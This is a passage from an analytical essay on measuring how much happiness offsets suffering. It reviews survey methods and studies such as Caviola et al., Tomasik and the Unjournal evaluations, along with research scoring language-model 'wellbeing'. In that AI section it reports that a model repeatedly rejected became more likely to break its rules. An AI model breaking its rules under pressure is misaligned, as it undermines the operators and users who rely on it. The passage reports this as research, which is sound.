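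Suffering and happiness may not lie on a single scale with one zero. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain has one scale running from unpleasant to pleasant or a separate scale for each. If there are two, dreamless sleep is at zero on both, while a funeral full of funny stories may be high on both. People could be indifferent between the sleep and the funeral and call both neutral, although the funeral contains suffering and happiness. A researcher who scored the funeral 0 would, without noticing, be treating its happiness as cancelling out its suffering.

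### Setting a bundle against nothing

The last remedy puts the good and bad experiences together and asks whether the combination is better than nothing. If an hour of intense pain has a value of −*P* and an hour of great joy has a value of *J*, the pain together with *k* hours of joy is worth

*kJ* − *P*

This is above zero when *k* is greater than *P*/*J*. Someone who is indifferent at *k* = 10 therefore thinks the hour of pain is 10 times as bad as an hour of joy is good. The zero comes from the option of having neither, so the researcher doesn't need to find it on the Bradley–Terry scale.

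The question should make clear that all the hours are additional. Otherwise, a respondent may assume that the joy would replace ordinary pleasant hours, and ask for more joy to compensate.

Suppose the answers are as follows.

| Hours of joy offered for an hour of intense pain | Share who accept | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | |
| 3 | 30% | 20 points |
| 10 | 50% | 20 points |
| 100 | 60% | 10 points |
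| 1,000 | 62% | 2 points |

Half the respondents accept an hour of pain in return for 10 hours of joy, so the median rate is 10. The exchange rate is also 10 if the joy and the pain are equally intense.

The shares level off near the bottom of the table. Another 10% of respondents accept when the offer rises from 10 hours to 100, but only 2% more accept when it rises from 100 to 1,000. If each further tenfold increase added a fifth as many people as the one before, the total would never exceed 62.5%. This suggests that about 38% would refuse however many hours were offered, as people with a lexical view would.

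The data do not prove this. A thousand hours is only about two months of waking life, and some of the 38% might accept ten years. Others may refuse because they don't believe anyone could feel great joy for two months, or because they dislike deals that involve pain. The researcher should offer much larger amounts before asking whether any amount would be enough.

If 38% really do refuse at any exchange rate, the mean rate is undefined because these people have no number to enter, and treating their answer as infinity makes the mean infinite. As with the slider, substituting a finite number largely determines the result. Using 1,000 gives a mean of about 400, and using 10,000 gives about 3,800.

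Leaving the refusers out is no better. The mean for the remaining 62% could be anywhere from about 6 to 53, depending on where people's rates fall between the amounts offered. At the top of that range, the 2% who accept only at 1,000 hours account for most of the total. Leaving out the refusers also lowers the median from 10 to just over 3, which makes the group look much more willing to accept pain than it is.

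The median of all respondents stays at 10 whatever large number the researcher enters for the refusers. If more than half refused every amount, the median answer would be "no amount", which is also a meaningful result. The researcher should report the 38% alongside the median, because the median would also be 10 if the refusers had instead accepted at 20.

The bundles also provide a check on the Bradley–Terry scores. For intense pain to be 10 times as far from the neutral point as great joy, the neutral point would have to be at a score of about 0.46. The pleasant hour scores 0, so it would then count as a bad experience. Distances between scores probably do not measure value, though it is also possible that ten hours of joy are not worth ten times as much as one.

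### When experiences do not add up

The calculation with bundles assumes additivity, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. This is easy to justify for length. Two rods laid end to end have the same combined length whichever comes first, and if one rod is longer than another, adding the same piece to both never reverses that. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, argues that adding wellbeing also requires some natural way of joining the things that have it, which must satisfy similar conditions. One candidate is to put segments of a life one after another, as the bundle does.

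The order of the pain and the joy can break additivity. A respondent might accept the pain in exchange for six hours of joy if the pain comes first, because relief would make the joy greater, but want fourteen hours if it comes last, because dread would spoil the hours before it. No fixed values for the pain and the joy can explain both answers. The researcher can randomise the order and report both exchange rates, or tell respondents that they would neither dread the pain nor remember it, although few people can imagine that reliably.

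The exchange rate also depends on how duration is measured. The Global Priorities Institute lists it as an open question whether to measure an experience by the clock or by how long it seems to the person having it. Suppose an hour of pain seems to last three hours, and an hour of joy seems to last half an hour. A rate of ten hours of joy to one hour of pain by the clock is then five hours to three as felt, or about 1.7 to 1. An hour of unbroken pain may also be worse than sixty separate minutes of it, in which case multiplying the badness of one minute by 60 would understate how bad the hour is.

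Diminishing value is the most troublesome for the bundle example because it can imitate a lexical view. Suppose each hour of joy is worth 5% less than the one before. The total value of the joy after *k* hours, measured in first hours, is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ = 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

This never reaches 20, however long the joy lasts. A respondent who thinks the pain is 10 times as bad as the first hour of joy is good accepts at 14 hours, and one who thinks it is 19 times as bad accepts at 59. One who thinks it is 21 times as bad refuses any number of hours, even though she has no objection to trading happiness for suffering and her exchange rate is finite. A group of people like this would also produce a plateau.

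To find out, the researcher can double both sides of the trade. If values add up, someone who accepts one hour of pain for 14 hours of joy should also accept two hours of pain for 28. With the 5% decline, the respondent who accepted 14 hours would refuse two hours of pain for any amount of joy, because two hours of pain are as bad as 20 first hours of joy are good, and the declining hours can never add up to that much. The researcher can also offer one joyful hour a week for many years. If some of the 38% then accept, they were worried that each further hour of joy would be worth less.

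### A zero point for language models

Richard Ren and colleagues used the same kind of method on language models in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). They report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. According to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #72*, the paper takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious.

Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, describes how researchers gave 56 AI models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They also used images and audio clips. They then fitted a Thurstone-type statistical model that gave each experience an average value and its own variance, whereas Thurstone's Case V assumes equal variances. Comparisons between bundles of options suggested that the gaps between scores were meaningful,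 as well as the order of the scores.

A model that picks the first conversation could have been happy in both or sad in both, so these answers don't show where zero lies. Ren and colleagues used a further technique to locate an absolute zero, so that scores could be positive or negative. The Center for AI Safety's project page lists average scores of +2.30 for positive personal reflection, +0.70 for coding, +0.13 for legal tasks, −0.04 for nonsensical input, −0.33 for tedious tasks and −1.63 for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, attributes these scores to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

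Whether many experiences count as positive or negative depends on where the zero is. If it were 0.35 lower, nonsensical input, writing bad news, playing a girlfriend or boyfriend and tedious tasks would become positive experiences, even though the model would still make the same choices. The zero also affects the Center for AI Safety's AI Wellbeing Index, which measures the share of interactions that are not confidently negative. The center reports that larger models are less happy than smaller ones from the same family. That comparison is valid only if the technique finds the zero equally well in both.

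Other measures provide some support for the scores. Models also rated single experiences from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning neither happy nor unhappy. According to Williams, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores across 42 models, and agreement was better in larger models. Models that could end a conversation were more likely to do so when its predicted score was low, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others.

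Williams accepts that the models' answers are fairly coherent, but argues that this doesn't show the scores measure how anything feels. A model could prefer one conversation to another without either being pleasant or unpleasant. It could also be judging which conversation is appropriate. A model that has learned to regard rule-breaking requests as harmful might call conversations with such requests sad, and end them, for that reason alone. Or it could be playing a character, since a question about which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy.

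Human answers have a milder version of this problem. A runner may prefer a marathon to an afternoon on the sofa even though the marathon feels worse, so her choices don't directly measure how she feels. But we have good independent reasons to believe she feels something, and those reasons are missing for a language model.

The researchers also used the internal activity of twelve of the models to predict choices. These predictions were 82.9% accurate, almost as accurate as those from the fitted scores (84.6%). Williams replies that this shows the internal activity contains the information, but not that the information works like pleasure or pain, because the researchers did not change the activity to see what the models would do.

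Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measuring such states. They would test whether several measures agree, whether the state predicts behaviour in new settings, and whether a model trained to have a different state still differs from the original after an identical conversation. In preliminary experiments on Google's Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting the model's answers raised its signs of frustration and made it more likely to break rules. But they define functional welfare by how a model behaves when it is doing well or badly relative to its goals, so a model could pass all their tests without having a neutral point between pleasure and pain.

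Williams proposes an experiment that tests more directly whether a model feels anything. The model would choose between unlabelled buttons that raise, lower or leave unchanged the internal activity that supposedly corresponds to pleasure. If it kept choosing the button that raises this activity, especially when the activity started low, it would be acting like an animal in pain that seeks out a painkiller. To test for role-play, he would have the model play different characters. If its apparent pleasure in abstract debate rose when it played a philosopher and fell when it played an estate agent, the pleasure would more plausibly belong to the character than to the model.

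## What earlier surveys found

Few researchers have asked people directly how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt so far, with nine experiments and 5,776 respondents. Its four authors include Althaus, who proposed the N-ratio, and Mogensen, who derived a threshold for suffering from widely held beliefs. The respondents in the experiments described below were all Americans, and nearly all came from Mechanical Turk.

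### The share who must be happy

Study 1a had 474 respondents in two groups. One group imagined a world with 1,000 inhabitants. Some are extremely happy and constantly feel something like falling in love, and the rest are extremely unhappy and constantly feel something like being tortured. These respondents said what percentage of the inhabitants would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than that it doesn't. The average answer was 75.6%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

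The other group read about a world in which everyone alternates between bliss and agony, and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. Their average answer was 75.0%. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may find the question about a population hard and instead answer an easier one about what mixture would be acceptable in a single life. That would explain why the two averages match.

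An average of 75% is more lenient than it may sound, because it means that a world where 250 people in every 1,000 live in something like torture is just about worth having. The percentage format also hides lexical views, such as the view that no amount of bliss makes up for torture. Someone who holds that view can only answer 100%, but if nine other people answer 72%, the average is 74.8%, which still looks like a ratio of three to one.

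Being tortured is probably more intense than falling in love, so the answers to Study 1a mix the intensity of an experience with its moral weight. Study 1c was an attempt to separate the two. Its 278 respondents read about an imagined world in which the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. Anyone there who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall, or good if the happy part lasted very slightly longer. The researchers excluded four people who did not accept this premise.

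On average, respondents wanted 61.8% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy 60.4% of the time, which are happiness-to-suffering rates of about 1.6 and 1.5. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of respondents answered 50% or 51%, as someone with a symmetric view would. For the overall average to be 61%, the rest must have averaged about 67%, a rate of two to one. So the sample seems to contain a large group who give suffering no extra weight and a larger group who give it roughly double weight, and there may be few people near the average rate of 1.5.

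In the questions about time, respondents had accepted that the people living these lives would consider 51% happiness enough, yet many of them asked for more. Caviola and colleagues point out that this is not a contradiction, since a strict negative utilitarian would also call some lives bad even though the people living them are glad to be alive. But Ord's worse-for-everyone argument applies to these respondents, because they would reject lives that everyone involved considers good.

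Study 1c covered only mild experiences, which the researchers thought people could more easily imagine as equally intense. The respondents might have weighted suffering more heavily if they had been choosing between agony and equally intense bliss.

Women asked for more happiness than men in Study 1a (78% against 72%). They also asked for more in the next two experiments, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. How happy respondents felt, at that moment or in general, made no difference to their answers. People who were more willing to relive the worst day of their lives in order to relive the best asked for slightly less happiness (a correlation of 0.11).

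### What happened when the intensities changed

The 356 respondents in Study 1b saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (feeling neither good nor bad) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). On this scale, −1 and +1 differ only slightly from neutral. The researchers then described a world of 1,000 people, as in Study 1a, but varied whether the happy people were extremely or mildly happy, and the unhappy people extremely or mildly unhappy. Each respondent saw one combination.

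We can work out what the answers imply if we read "extreme" as 100 and "mild" as 1. Suppose *h*% of people are happy at level *H*, and the rest are unhappy at a level *S* below zero. The world is exactly neutral when

*h* · *H* = *w* · (100 − *h*) · *S*

where *w* is how many times as much a unit of suffering counts as a unit of happiness. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = *hH* / ((100 − *h*)*S*)

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Answer if *w* were 1 | Implied *w* |
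|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% | 162 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |

In the second row, 82 people at +1 have 82 units of happiness between them, and 18 people at −100 have 1,800 units of suffering. These balance only if suffering counts about a twentieth as much as happiness. In the third row, suffering has to count 162 times as much as happiness. Presumably nobody holds either view, and the two contradict each other.

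Part of the explanation may be the wording. The scale called level 1 a "very mild" form of happiness, but the question asked about "mildly" happy people, so respondents may have pictured a level well above 1. If "mild" is a fraction *m* of "extreme" for both happiness and suffering, the second row gives *w* = 4.55*m* and the third gives *w* = 1.62/*m*. A single weight fits both rows if *m* is about 0.6 and *w* is about 2.7. That is close to the 2.6 in the first row, so these three rows are more consistent than they look in the table. But this fit assumes that people think mild unhappiness is about 60% as bad as the worst suffering imaginable, and it still doesn't match the fourth row.

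It seems more likely that many respondents chose a comfortable majority and adjusted it a little. Changing mild suffering to extreme suffering raised the average answer by 10 points when the happy people were extremely happy and by 17 when they were mildly happy. It would have risen by 49 points in both cases if respondents had weighted suffering and happiness equally and read the scale literally. When the suffering was mild, replacing extreme happiness with mild happiness made no statistically significant difference.

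These weights come from average percentages, so they do not describe any particular respondent. If one person answers 50% and another 90%, their rates are 1 and 9, but their average answer of 70% gives a rate of 2.3. The averages may also combine people who read the scale differently. Answers in the third row varied the most, with a standard deviation of 26 points. The average and standard deviation would be the same if a fifth of respondents had answered 10% and the rest 75%, so some people may have taken the intensities seriously while most ignored them. Asking each person about several combinations could test this, but Study 1b did not do so.

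Caviola and colleagues conclude that people want a larger majority of happy people when both experiences are extreme (72%) than when both are mild (65%). The evidence is borderline, since the difference was clear in a simple test but just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Their often-quoted summary, that people want 1.5 to 3 times as many happy people as unhappy ones, also mixes a result for experiences of equal intensity (1.5) with one for love and torture (3).

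### Adding one person to a world

In Study 2a, 157 respondents imagined a world of one million people who all feel neutral, and rated how much better or worse it would become if one more person lived there. The ratings ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 for no difference. The average rating was 5.06 for adding a person at +100 and 3.08 for adding one at −100. The first is 1.06 points above the midpoint and the second is 0.92 below it, but the difference between those two distances could easily be due to chance.

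The researchers had expected people to find the unhappy addition worse than the happy one was good. In Study 2b, they repeated the experiment with 369 people from another recruitment site, Prolific, and varied the number of people already in the world.

| World before the addition | Happy person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 1.06 better | 0.92 worse |
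| No people | 1.64 better | 1.62 worse |
| Ten billion neutral people | 0.74 better | 0.86 worse |

Again there was no significant difference between the happy and unhappy additions. A reader raised the worry that respondents might have been thinking about effects on other people, such as the joy a happy child brings its parents. One of the authors replied that the results looked the same in the empty world, where there is nobody else to affect.

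If value adds up across people, these results conflict with the earlier ones. When a happy person adds as much value as an unhappy one takes away, a world where 51% of people are happy and 49% are unhappy is good overall, so nobody should require 61% or 75% to be happy. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole.

The ratings may also be unsuitable for measuring a rate. Respondents had only three steps on each side of the midpoint, and they were not told that one step of "better" should represent as much value as one step of "worse". Someone who thinks the unhappy life is three times as bad as the happy one is good might still see both as small changes to a world of a million people, and choose 5 and 3. Studies 2a and 2b are stronger evidence that most people do not regard adding a happy person as neutral than that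 they use a rate of 1.

The economist Dean Spears reached a similar conclusion about happy additions using another method. As Caviola and colleagues describe it, he told people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that both a life full of suffering and a life full of happiness would be relevant to the decision, while 15% thought only the suffering would be. He did not ask how much each fact mattered, so the 75% could include someone with a rate of 10.

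Spears asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more". When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population, but only 46% preferred the larger one when the lives were excellent, and 35% when they were good. Respondents seem to have given suffering extra weight, though some said in comments that they were worried about overpopulation.

### Smaller surveys with much higher rates

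Judging a world from outside is easier than having to cause suffering. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gives one person a minute of intense pain. In return, another person would get ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, or ten other people would get one minute each, but everybody refused.

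Rozin and Royzman then asked how large the benefit would have to be. When one person would get all the pleasure, the lowest answer was 800 minutes. When the pleasure would go to many people for a minute each, all but one respondent said no number of people would be enough. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a rate, and naming any amount meant agreeing to hurt someone who had not consented. Those who refused may therefore have been following a rule against using people rather than judging how bad pain is.

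Caviola and colleagues ran a pilot in which 172 people considered pressing a button to create a new world. The world would contain 10 people who generally suffer, and participants said how many generally happy people it would also need before they would press the button. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each suffering person, according to Vinding's essay *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering.

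The pilot differed from Study 1a in its answer format as well as the button. Pilot respondents wrote a number with no upper limit, whereas those in Study 1a wrote a percentage. On a percentage scale, a ratio of 3 to 1 is 75% and 100 to 1 is only 99%. Someone who wants "a large majority" might write 80% on one form and 1,000 people on the other without noticing that the first means 4 to 1 and the second 100 to 1. Testing both formats with and without the button would show how much the format and the button each contribute.

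Tomasik, in *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, avoided the problem of hurting others by asking about the respondent's own life. On 17 November 2015 he paid 100 people a dollar each to answer a short list of questions, and kept 99 sets of answers. In one question, a genie offers to add years of "happy, youthful, and interesting life" to the end of the respondent's life if the respondent is first covered in petrol and burned for one minute. Respondents chose how many years they would need to accept, or said they would refuse any number.

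According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% of the 99 respondents refused any number of years. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even the low end is about a third. This is the best evidence so far that a large minority would answer "no amount" if the survey offered that option. Tomasik was surprised that so many people shared his aversion to intense suffering.

He also lists several reasons for caution. He never told respondents that the genie could be trusted, and some may have thought they would stay burned afterwards. Others may not want to live much longer, however happy they would be. The large numbers in the list of answers could also have influenced people. All of these except the large numbers could make someone with a finite exchange rate refuse the trade. As in Study 1a, women were more averse to the suffering than men were.

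Tomasik's results are hard to reconcile with Study 1a. A world in which a quarter of the population constantly feels tortured contains vastly more suffering than one minute of burning, yet the average respondent in Study 1a accepted such a world in exchange for the happiness of the rest. Perhaps people are more careful when the pain is their own. A minute of burning is also much easier to picture than 250 anonymous people who feel "similar to" being tortured.

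*Survey Results* (2016), by Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reports 1,090 responses from people on Twitter and Tumblr. He asked them to consider only their own interests. In one question, they chose between dying painlessly now and working as a McDonald's cashier for 16 hours a day, every day, until they could no longer do the job. In another, they chose between living unhappily to 120 and living happily for ten more years. He also asked what minimum chance of going to Heaven they would need to prefer a world with Heaven and Hell to one where death is the end.

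The question about Heaven is a standard gamble with oblivion as the zero point. At least 29% of the sample (320 people) wanted to be certain of Heaven, so their answers give no finite rate. Another 69 would accept certain damnation. They may dread oblivion more than any suffering, or have pictured a fairly tolerable Hell, as one commenter on the results did.

Alexander expected answers to the different questions to correlate, so that people who preferred death to the McDonald's job would also prefer the short happy life. Most of the answers did correlate, but only weakly. This is discouraging for Althaus's plan in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* to rank people by a general N-ratio, but it isn't conclusive, because the answers also depend on fear of death and on what people find tedious. The respondents were mostly readers of one blog, and several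 complained that they could not imagine being generally unhappy without wishing they had never been born.

### The Unjournal evaluation

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two experts assess *Population ethical intuitions*. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025), the first rated the paper highly and the second was moderately favourable. Both also raised objections that affect the exchange rate.

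Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, reviewed the paper in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025). He thinks the authors overlooked one way to explain why their results seem to contradict each other. They asked participants what percentage of happy people would make a world positive, but not what percentage of unhappy people would make it negative.

Suppose a respondent calls a world good only if at least 75% of its people are happy, bad only if at least 75% are unhappy, and neither in between. She treats happiness and suffering alike, but her answer to the question in Study 1a would suggest that she gives suffering triple weight, and her answer to the reversed question would suggest that she gives happiness triple weight. If many people think this way, the result of Study 1a is consistent with the symmetrical ratings in Study 2a.

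This objection is serious and also applies to Study 1c. However, the question defined a positive world as one that it would be better to have than not to have, which leaves less room for a middle zone than the word "positive" alone. The people who answered 50% or 51% evidently had no such zone. But respondents could not say that they were undecided, and someone who is unsure may well want a safety margin before approving of a world with suffering in it. Asking half of a new sample the reversed question would be an inexpensive way to test this.

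The second evaluator, an anonymous experimental economist, argues in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) that the utilitarian framework leaves out much of what makes human lives go well. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluation, quotes this evaluator's complaint that the researchers forced respondents into that framework. People who reject adding up happiness still had to answer, and the researchers analysed their answers as moral judgements. Study 1c instead made respondents accept the assumptions first, but this removed those who may have had good reasons to object.

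The evaluator also doubts that respondents could do the arithmetic. In another of the experiments, only 35% of those who read about happy populations, and 26% of those who read about unhappy ones, correctly worked out that two populations had the same total. Respondents also had no experience of choosing between populations and earned nothing extra for answering carefully. They may have given the answer they thought proper. The evaluator accepts that this should affect all groups in an experiment equally, so it casts more doubt on figures such as 75% than on the differences between groups.

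The paper contains a partial answer to the complaint about forcing. In Study 2b, respondents could say that a question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2% did. In Study 1c, only four people rejected the assumptions, so excluding them cannot have changed much. But rating one additional person is easier than choosing a percentage for a whole world, and people who consider two worlds incomparable may still think the question makes sense. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this second point. They also accept that people value things other than happiness, and give the example of Van Gogh, whose life may have been worth living even if it contained more suffering than happiness.

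The second evaluator's last objection is to phrases such as "people believe", because the researchers are reporting an average of different moral positions, which may not be anyone's actual view. The 1.5 from Study 1c is one such average. The authors do say that a substantial proportion of respondents weighed happiness and suffering equally, and they show the distribution of answers in Study 1c. Reinstein would also like to see medians and measures of uncertainty.

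### MacAskill and Vinding

The philosopher William MacAskill and Magnus Vinding have drawn opposite lessons from these experiments. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that creating people with happy lives is good. Many philosophers think that creating a happy person is neutral, although creating a miserable one is bad. MacAskill cites the symmetrical ratings for added people as evidence that the public does not share this view.

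Vinding agrees that MacAskill describes those ratings correctly, but thinks they give a misleading picture of the whole study. On average, respondents wanted three happy people for each tortured one, and wanted a majority of happy people even when the experiences were equally intense. The pilot with the button gave a rate of 100. Vinding thinks that, for setting priorities, whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones matters more than whether creating happy people is good.

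MacAskill's ratings are clearly above the midpoint, which is enough to show that people do not regard adding happy people as neutral. Vinding's claim that people give more weight to suffering than to happiness is compatible with this. Their real disagreement is about what people would want for a very large future population, and Vinding's evidence on this is Study 3a.

In Study 3a, 789 people compared civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in population size. They read that the inhabitants had several Earth-like planets and no problems with overpopulation. About half the participants judged happy civilisations and the rest judged unhappy ones. Everyone then judged civilisations whose people felt neutral. Ratings ran from 1, a strong preference for the smaller population, to 7, a strong preference for the larger one, with 4 meaning no preference.

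| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

As the populations grew, respondents' preference for the larger happy population weakened, and at the largest size they slightly preferred the smaller one. Their preference for the smaller unhappy population grew stronger. In his essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding infers that people consider it more important to prevent a huge miserable population than to create a huge happy one. He expects the gap to be at least as wide for populations of trillions, but acknowledges that nobody has asked about populations that large.

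The ratings for neutral populations complicate this because they also fell as the populations grew. Respondents seem to have disliked large populations in general, and several mentioned overcrowding despite the instructions. If we subtract the neutral ratings, happiness raises the rating by 0.47 points at the smallest size and 0.23 at the largest, while unhappiness lowers it by 1.61 points at the smallest size and 1.16 at the largest. On this rough measure, concern about suffering does not grow with population size, but it remains much stronger than enthusiasm for happiness, and the ratio between them rises from about 3.4 to 5. These results support the core of Vinding's inference but give less reason to extrapolate it.

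Other results suggest that respondents found these questions difficult. When they were free to choose the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation, their median answer was 100 people, and the researchers could not explain why it wasn't zero.

Vinding argues that political institutions that represented these views would give priority to preventing the worst futures. He does not claim that popularity alone would make this right. He also cites a Future of Life Institute survey of 14,866 people in which minimising suffering was the most popular aim for a future civilisation, ranked most important by about a third of respondents. This ranking doesn't show the rate at which people would trade suffering against happiness, since someone who gives the two equal weight could also put suffering first if they expect a lot of it.

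### Later uses of the figures

Reinstein looked for studies that followed up on *Population ethical intuitions*, using citation searches and two AI research tools, and found none. He recommends repeating the experiments in several countries with different wordings. For now, the figures of 1.5 and 3 are each based on a single experiment with a few hundred American online workers.

People have used them anyway. In *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (2022, revised 2026), Contestabile applies them to a worldwide poll in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average between 2005 and 2011 was 5.3. Contestabile treats 5, the middle of the scale, as neutral and gives scores below it double weight, a rough average of the factors from 1.5 to 3. This turns the world's balance negative.

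He calls this result provisional, but it depends on the neutral point at least as much as on the rate. Some of the estimates Dupret and Plant collected put the neutral point near 2. The average person would then be 3.3 points above neutral, and because the scale starts at 0, nobody could be more than 2 points below it. Doubling the weight of scores below neutral would lower the average by at most 2 points, so the balance would stay positive however the answers were distributed.

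## Testing whether the answers can be trusted

The rates of 1.5 and 3 come from respondents who answered each question once. Some would have answered differently if asked again two weeks later, but nobody knows how many. A rate that changes from week to week, or with the wording of the questions, would be a poor guide for a charity or an AI developer.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to repeat some questions on another day. The researcher swaps the two options and reorders the details, so that people judge the case again instead of repeating an answer they remember.

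Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with choices about which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Respondents answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but many dropped out, and the results come from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

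Hardly anybody changed their mind on the easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient. On the controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer to each of the six pairs every time they saw it.

Two surveys would disagree more often than these percentages suggest. If someone gives her less usual answer 14% of the time, her answers on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

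Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that people wavered more when their own scores for the two patients were close. Carelessness does not seem to explain the wavering. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6). They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

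Hard questions are difficult to answer consistently, but they are the ones needed to measure an exchange rate. If a respondent wants three happy months in return for a painful one, her answer to an offer of 50 months reveals little about her rate. The Bradley–Terry model predicts some wavering around three, so the researcher should check how far it extends. If the respondent sometimes accepts two months and sometimes refuses four, her rate is still roughly three. But if she also refuses 50 months half the time, her answers don't establish a rate.

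Repeating a question also shows whether an even split comes from people disagreeing with one another or from guessing. For one pair of kidney patients, 53% of all choices went to one patient, but individuals made their own usual choice 86% of the time, so most of the split came from disagreement.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all pairs. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 74% or so for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since the same-person figure was only 88–89% even for simulated people who followed a fixed rule without mistakes.

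### Changes of mind

If a respondent says on Monday that three happy months would outweigh a given period of suffering, and on Friday says it would take ten, she may have been tired on Friday. Or she may have thought about the question and decided that three was too low, in which case the researcher should use the later answer.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for ways to tell the two apart. They ran a larger kidney study of up to five sessions and analysed the answers of the 404 people who completed at least three. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

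They then looked at which features drove each person's choices in each session. Among the 147 people with the steadiest answers and models, choices came to depend more and more on the single most important feature. These people may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have been working out what they cared about. Another 153 people were unsteady on both measures, and the importance they gave to different features shifted a good deal between sessions. (The researchers divided people at the median of each measure, so about half were bound to count as unsteady.)

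The difference matters when training AI systems on such answers. One kind of model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed their answer. A researcher can learn more by showing the respondent both answers and asking which she stands by. "I hadn't thought about the pain keeping her awake" is a good reason to use the new answer, whereas "I've no idea why I said that" suggests noise. This won't detect slower changes, and the study didn't either, since it lasted two weeks at most. Of the 1,410 people who took part, those who kept coming back may have been unusually conscientious, so the study's figures may also be too favourable.

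### Checking answers against one another

Some tests need only one session. One is to look for cycles. Suppose a respondent compares three people over the same eleven months:

- Maria has a month of back pain and four happy months, and sleeps through the rest.
- Olga has an hour of torture and ten happy months, and sleeps through the rest.
- Nadia sleeps throughout.

The respondent thinks Maria did better than Nadia, Nadia did better than Olga, and Olga did better than Maria. No set of scores can fit this, because Maria would need a score both higher and lower than Olga's. Perhaps the respondent focused on pain when one woman had none, and counted happy months when both had some pain.

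A few cycles are not a concern. Comparing three experiences in pairs has eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles, so random answers produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten experiences make 120 groups of three, so random answers would produce about 30 cycles. A respondent with three or four cycles among close options is probably wavering. If the same cycle comes back when she repeats the questions, the software will still produce scores, but a Bradley–Terry model is wrong for her.

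Answers should also change with the amounts being compared. Suppose people want three happy months to make up for one painful month, and a similar group wants four happy months to make up for six painful ones. The first group's rate is 3 happy months per painful month, and the second group's is 0.67. People are probably reacting to "some pain" and "some happiness" without taking in the numbers. Diminishing returns from happiness cannot explain the difference, because they would make the second group ask for more than 18 months. The same insensitivity to amounts appeared in Europe in the equivalence questions for the disability weights, and in many answers about mild and extreme experiences in the study by Caviola and colleagues.

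A third check is to reverse the question, which Caviola and colleagues did not do. A respondent with a rate of 3 should say that three happy months make up for one painful month, and that two painful months cancel out six happy ones. If she instead says that cancelling out the six happy months would take four painful ones, her two answers imply rates of 3 and 1.5. She may be confused, or she may have the kind of middle zone Bruers described. The researcher should report the range, because an average of 2.25 would hide it.

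### Evidence that moral trade-offs are coherent

People do better on some tests of consistency than these problems suggest. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people about a war that one country is certain to win. If that country avoids bombing civilians, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also kill fewer civilians, with every four civilian deaths saving about six soldiers. Respondents judged which choice was morally right in 21 versions with different numbers.

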